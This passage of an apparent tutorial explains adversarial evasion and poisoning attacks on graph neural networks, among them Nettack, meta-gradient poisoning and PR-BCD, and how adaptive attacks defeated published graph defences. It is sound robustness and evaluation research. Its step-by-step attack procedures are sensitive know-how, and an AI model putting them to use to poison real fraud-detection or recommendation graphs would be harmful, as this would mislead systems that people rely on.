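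The next check is to count the zeros in the input gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry was zero and that PGD with the cross-entropy loss was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work, as it had against defensive distillation.

Accuracy should fall to zero at a large enough ε, so a curve that stays above zero can reveal a failed attack. Another sign of failure is an attack that succeeds less often when its limits are loosened, as APGD did in the L1 tests on the vision transformer. Either result, like the other signs of gradient masking, means that a new attack is needed before anyone reports the accuracy.

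When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. If a transfer test then uses that unaltered image to attack a second network, the second network looks more robust than it is. For transfer tests, it is better to save the image with the highest loss, even if it did not fool the first network.

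## What changes when the input is a graph?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, such as scientific papers and the citations that link them. An adjacency matrix A records the edges, with one row and one column per node. The entry for nodes u and v is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. In an undirected graph, each edge sets two entries to 1, (u, v) and (v, u). Nodes usually have features too, such as the words in each paper.

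In node classification, a model uses the known classes of some nodes to predict the classes of the rest. Most attack experiments use small graphs. Cora has 2,708 machine learning papers in seven subjects and 5,429 citation links, and a variant called Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. Citeseer is a similar collection of papers, and PolBlogs contains liberal and conservative political blogs.

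The usual target is a graph convolutional network (GCN). Each layer replaces a node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers, then multiplies the result by trained weights. With two layers, the logits are

Z = Â·max(0, ÂXW₁)·W₂,

where X holds the features, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights. To get Â from A, the network adds an edge from every node to itself and divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. A node's degree is its number of edges, here including the added one. After two layers, a node's predicted class can depend on any node up to two edges away.

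### What no longer carries over from images

Edges, like the features of Android apps, are either present or absent, so a sign step with ε = 0.1 has no meaning. The natural measure is L0 distance, the number of edges added or deleted. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, and a typical budget of 5% of its edges lets the attacker add or delete an edge between 271 of them.

Changing one edge in a graph can alter the predictions for many nodes, whereas changing one photograph affects only that photograph's label. An attacker can change a node's predicted class without touching the node or its edges. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gives the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how a model classifies another account.

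The model also often trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it has to classify. If the attacker changes edges before training, the weights change too, and this is called a poisoning attack. The image attacks in the earlier sections are evasion attacks, which change the input after training, when the weights are fixed.

Nobody can look at a graph with thousands of nodes and see whether someone has altered it. Researchers have limited the number of flips, the share of a node's edges that may change, or the effect on the whole graph's statistics, but they don't agree on which of these limits defines a small change.

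### Scoring an edge flip

Gradients still help to choose edges if the attacker treats the entries of A as ordinary numbers for the calculation. Flipping an entry changes it by 1 − 2A, which is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. The estimated rise in the loss L is therefore

score = (1 − 2A)·dL/dA.

Here are the scores for four pairs of nodes:

| Pair | Edge now? | Gradient dL/dA | Score | Effect of flipping |
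|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.8 | 0.8 | Deleting the edge raises the loss |
| 2 | Yes | 0.3 | −0.3 | Deleting the edge lowers the loss |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | Adding an edge raises the loss |
| 4 | No | −0.9 | −0.9 | Adding an edge lowers the loss |

The best flip deletes the first edge. The fourth pair has the largest gradient, but to follow it the attacker would have to lower an entry that is already 0. In an undirected graph, the attacker adds the gradients of each pair's two entries before scoring the pair.

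This is the linear estimate that the fast gradient sign method uses, but an attacker with a budget of k flips makes only the k flips with the highest positive scores.

The estimate is less reliable for edges because a flip is such a large step. Suppose a simplified network averages each node's number with its neighbours' numbers and predicts class A if the average is positive. A node with the number −0.1 has one neighbour with the number 1, so its average is 0.45. The attacker can make one flip:

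| Flip | Estimated fall in the average | Actual fall | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the link to the neighbour | 0.275 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Add a link to a node with the number −0.3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The gradient favours adding the new link over deleting the old one, but adding the new link leaves the node in class A, while deleting the old one would have changed its class. The gradient is wrong here because each flip also changes how many numbers the network averages. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true changes in loss on real graphs and found that even the signs often differed.

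### Choosing edges by gradient

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed GradArgmax, one of the first gradient attacks on graphs. It picks the pairs of nodes with the largest absolute gradients, adding an edge where the gradient is positive and deleting one where it is negative. Taken literally, this rule would choose the fourth pair in the table of scores, which has a negative gradient but no edge to delete.

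In their tests on node classification, the attacker could delete only one edge, no more than two steps from the target node. With so few options, the team could also try every deletion and find the best possible result. The table gives the GCN's accuracy:

| Edge deleted | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Chosen at random | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
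| Chosen by gradient | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Best possible | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

PubMed is a third citation graph, and Finance contains a day of online transactions between buyers, sellers and credit cards. Using the gradient to choose deletions came within about one percentage point of the best possible attack on all four graphs, so the gradient can be a good basis for choosing them despite its errors.

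GradArgmax did worse when the model had to classify a whole graph. Dai and colleagues generated random graphs and trained networks to tell whether each had one, two or three separate parts. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the most accurate network scored 97.9% without an attack and 75.5% under GradArgmax. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising sets of changes, lowered the score to 42.5%. The team thinks gradients failed because the network pools all its nodes before classifying the graph, which makes the gradients similar for most pairs of nodes.

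They also trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. It chooses one end of an edge and then the other, and receives a reward of 1 if the final graph fools the classifier and −1 if not. It needs only the predicted labels, and it lowered the same network's accuracy to 49.5%. On new graphs, where it could not query the network, accuracy was 44.7%.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, skip any pair of nodes whose link can't change in the direction of its gradient, which amounts to choosing the pair with the highest score. They flip one edge, recompute all the gradients and repeat, as in the iterated attacks on images. To make a GCN misclassify a paper in the Cora citation network, their attack had to change 2.54 links on average, or 3.21 if it could change only the paper's own links. Random changes needed an average of 16.99, counting each failure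 as only 20 links.

Nodes with more links are harder to attack. On PolBlogs, a much denser graph, the attack needed 8.42 links on average and fooled the GCN on 88% of the target nodes, compared with all of them on Cora.

### Nettack and the linearised network

Zügner and colleagues avoided gradients for edges altogether. Their attack, Nettack, removes the non-linear step from the GCN, so that the two weight matrices merge into one matrix W and the logits become

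Z = Â²XW.

For a target node v of class y, the attack raises the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

max over c ≠ y of Z_vc − Z_vy.

This is Carlini and Wagner's margin with the sign reversed. The attack works as follows:

1. Train the linear model on the original graph.
2. List the edges and features that the attacker may change.
3. Calculate the margin after each possible edge flip. One flip alters only a few entries of Â², so a short formula gives the exact new values.
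4. Find the best change to a feature, such as adding a word to a paper. Here the gradient is exact, because the logits are linear in X.
5. Make whichever change helps most and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The result is exact only for the linear model and for one change at a time. The greedy search can miss a better combination of changes, and the changes may affect the real GCN differently.

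Nettack also limits how the graph as a whole may change. In many real graphs, the number of edges per node roughly follows a power law, so most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. The attack fits a power law to these counts before and after the changes, and allows a flip only if a test statistic for the difference stays below 0.004. Two random samples from the same power law would exceed that value 95% of the time. For features, the attack adds only words that often occur alongside words already in the paper. Without that rule, it added "david" to papers on neural networks.

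In the main test, Nettack could make two more changes than the target node had edges. The team then retrained the GCN on the altered graph, so this was a poisoning attack. These are the shares of target nodes that the GCN still classified correctly:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient sign method, adapted to edges | 3% | 7% | 41% |
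| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack through five neighbours only | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The gradient method did nearly as well as Nettack on the citation graphs but worse than random links on PolBlogs. Chen and colleagues found that their own gradient attack beat Nettack on Cora, needing 3.21 changes where Nettack needed 6.09. The comparison favoured their attack because it used the real GCN's gradients and had no degree test to satisfy. Nettack is still a common test, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes it.

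### Turning edges into probabilities

Greedy attacks never reconsider a flip. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, applied PGD to edges instead, so that the attacker can keep revising the whole set of changes. Each pair of nodes i gets a number sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the altered matrix is

A′ = A + (1 − 2A)·s,

multiplied entry by entry. With s = 1 the edge flips completely, and values in between give the network partial edges during the search. The attack proceeds as follows:

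1. Take a gradient step on all the sᵢ.
2. If their total exceeds the budget, subtract the same amount from every sᵢ and clip the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the amount that makes the total equal the budget.
3. Repeat, for example 200 times.
4. Treat each sᵢ as the probability of flipping that pair. Draw 20 random sets of flips and keep the most damaging one within the budget.

Suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step gives (1.2, 0.7, 0.3, −0.1). Subtracting 0.45 and clipping gives (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which adds up to 1. A random draw then flips only the first pair 56% of the time, only the second 6%, and both 19%. The attacker has to discard the draws that flip both because they exceed the budget.

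Xu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with a loss modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. They define their version with probabilities instead of logits, which had worked badly on images. The table shows a trained GCN's error after the attacker flipped 5% as many pairs as the graph had edges:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy, by gradient | 25.2% | 34.6% |
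| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini and Wagner type of loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE is a simple baseline that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. PGD did better than the greedy attack with either loss. PGD's main weakness is that a set of partial edge flips may fool the network even if no set of whole flips sampled from it does.

The team also used the attack for adversarial training. These are the errors on Cora:

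| Edges changed by the attacker | Ordinary training | Trained against 5% | Trained against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 18.2% | 21.3% |
| 5% | 27.9% | 22.0% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 32.7% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| 20% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 33.5% |

Training against attacks that changed 5% of edges gave good protection at that budget but almost none at 10%. Dai and colleagues had tried deleting random edges during training, which takes less computation, but this only raised accuracy on Cora under their one-edge gradient attack from 71.3% to 72.5%. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a second network to generate the perturbations, which avoids running a gradient attack at every training step. These perturbations can change features, edges, weights or the network's internal representations.

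### Poisoning through the training process

Nettack trains its linear model once and ignores how the weights will change when the defender trains on the altered graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, took that training into account. Each training step computes new weights from the old weights and the graph:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α·∇L_train(θₜ, A).

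The final weights are therefore a function of A, and backpropagation through every training step gives the meta-gradient, the derivative of the loss after training with respect to the edges. It can include effects that an ordinary gradient leaves out. If the weights are fixed, an edge far from a test node has no effect on that node's prediction, but if the edge touches a training node, it may change the weights and so the prediction.

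The attacker doesn't know the test nodes' classes or the defender's model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a linear substitute on the known labels and use it to guess the others.
2. Train the substitute again from random weights for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Compute the loss on the guessed labels and its meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Multiply each meta-gradient by 1 − 2A and flip the pair with the highest score that passes Nettack's degree test.
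5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The score formula in the paper's main text has the wrong sign, because it uses the gradient of the negative loss. The algorithm in the appendix is correct.

With 5% of edges changed, a GCN trained on the poisoned graph had the following errors:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
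| Gradient after training only | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Meta-gradient | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

Without the training steps, the gradient was almost useless. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores citations, so the links had become harmful.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the weights learned on the poisoned graph. In a test with 25% of the edges changed, a GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph fell only from 85% to 83% accuracy when it classified nodes in the poisoned graph. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph was only about 50% accurate, even on the clean graph.

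About 80% of the changes on Cora-ML added edges, mostly between papers in different classes. This can't fully explain why the attack works, because DICE adds the same kind of edge with far less effect. Zügner and Günnemann found no clear difference between the new edges and ordinary ones in their position in the graph or their nodes' degrees.

Later work applies poisoning to other tasks and models. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to attack models that predict edges between nodes. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) studies graph networks combined with language models, and focuses on edges because earlier attacks on edges did more damage than attacks on features.

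### Graphs with millions of nodes

The PGD attack stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. On PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, such an attack takes about 20 GB of memory. For a graph of 111 million papers, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 49 million GB.

One way to save memory is to search only near the target. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) does this with a simplified linear substitute. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, search the whole graph in small random parts. Their main attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works as follows:

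1. Choose a random block of node pairs, larger than the budget, and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step for those pairs only and project the result onto the budget, as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs whose probabilities are above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, replace the lowest so that half the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the probabilities and draw the final flips.

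On a large graph, the attack tests only a tiny fraction of all node pairs, but it doesn't need to find the best edge flips because many different ones do harm. On Cora-ML, changing 10% of edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while ordinary PGD lowered it to 66.2%.

Geisler and colleagues also found a problem with the loss when an attacker shares one budget among many nodes. Suppose that there are two classes and three nodes. The correct class leads by 3 at the first node and by 0.5 at the second, and trails by 3 at the third. The table shows how much each loss rises per unit fall in the lead:

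| Loss | Lead of 3 | Lead of 0.5 | Already wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Carlini and Wagner margin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

When an attack on a graph shares one budget among many nodes, it can waste that budget on the wrong ones. Image attacks don't have this problem because each image has its own budget. Cross-entropy directs most of the effort at nodes that the network already misclassifies. The Carlini and Wagner margin ignores those nodes but treats all correctly classified nodes equally, whether they are close to the boundary or confidently classified. The attacker may therefore spend the whole budget on confident nodes without changing any of their classes. The tanh margin, tanh(highest wrong logit − correct logit), concentrates on nodes close to the boundary. On common datasets, losses that favour such nodes could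 double the strength of an attack.

On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of edges lowered accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. On the graph of 111 million papers, the attack targeted one node at a time and could change one edge for every four the node had. It succeeded about 90% of the time and needed only 11 GB of memory.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PR-BCD for poisoning as well as evasion. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) extends it to multigraphs, in which two nodes can have several edges between them, such as several payments between two bank accounts. That attack changes which nodes each edge connects instead of flipping entries of an adjacency matrix.

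### How adaptive attacks broke graph defences

Many graph defences started from a pattern in the edges that one attack adds. For example, in a citation graph, Nettack tends to link papers with few words in common, so a defence called Jaccard-GCN removes such links before training. An attacker who knows this can evade the filter by linking only papers that share enough words.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that almost none of the original evaluations used adaptive attacks. They chose seven popular defences before running any experiments and designed attacks for each. All seven were less robust than first reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN. They tested both poisoning and evasion, against single nodes and against the whole test set.

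SVD-GCN failed worst, with accuracy on Cora-ML falling to 24% in one test and 9% in another. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the graph's broad structure and filters out most of Nettack's changes. Gradients through the approximation are unstable, so the team replaced it during the attack with a simpler formula that weights each new edge by how much of it the filter would keep. They then tested the finished graph on the full defence, following the same idea as backward pass differentiable approximation for images.

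Attacking ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph along with its weights, took more trial and error. The first poisoned graphs worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. The team fixed this by training several models with different seeds and choosing one at random for each PGD step. They also left out a part of the defence's training loss that took a lot of computation.

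Several lessons from attacks on images applied directly to graphs. Cross-entropy was a poor attack loss, so the team used margin losses for single nodes and usually the tanh margin for whole graphs. PGD with meta-gradients often did better than Zügner and Günnemann's greedy attack. The altered graphs sometimes fooled other defences, so the team published them as a quick first test to run before an adaptive attack.

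*GPromptShield* (2026) also attributes these failures to hand-picked properties of edges. It describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who generate adversarial edges and train a detector to recognise what makes them unusual. This avoids relying on a single property, but an attacker who knows the detector can include its output in the attack loss, so the detector needs adaptive tests too.

### Does the node keep its true class?

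An attack exposes a model's error only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Dai and colleagues could guarantee this when the task was counting a graph's connected components, because they could recount after every change. They had no such check for citation graphs, so they allowed only one edge deletion near the target. They warned that deleting two or more edges would no longer be a small change, since most nodes have few edges.

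Nettack's budget is much larger. Suppose two classes are equally common, and links within a class are five times as likely as links between classes. A node with three links, all to class 1, has odds of about 125 to 1 of belonging to class 1. Nettack can make five changes to a node with three links, enough to delete all three and add two to class 2. That makes the odds about 25 to 1 for class 2, so even a perfect classifier given only the links would switch to class 2.

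The degree test doesn't prevent this. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) explains why. An attacker can remove an edge between two nodes of class 1 and another between two nodes of class 2, then reconnect the same four nodes with two edges that each join a class 1 node to a class 2 node. All four nodes keep their degrees. Repeating this can turn a graph in which similar nodes are linked into one in which dissimilar nodes are linked, without changing the degree distribution. For two kinds of random graph, the paper proves that this sort of rewiring is the most effective way to change what the edges reveal about the classes.

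The paper also considers over-robustness, in which a model keeps its old answer after the evidence for the true class has changed. In its experiments, preserving the degree distribution had no effect on over-robustness. Zügner and Günnemann had also found that the degree test didn't significantly weaken their attack, so the test seems to do little to keep changes harmless.

Whether flipping edges changes the true class depends on what the edges mean. A genetics paper doesn't become a paper about neural networks because somebody adds false citations to it, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. But if the class is a person's social circle, new friendships can really change it. The same number of flips can therefore be a fair test on one graph but not on another.

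*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite any edge, which real attackers may not be able to do. A fraudster, for example, can open new accounts more easily than delete a payment between two strangers. *PEANUT* (2026) studies an attack that adds new nodes and leaves the existing edges alone. The attacker queries the model once for its internal description of each node, then uses the main pattern in those descriptions to decide how to connect the new nodes.
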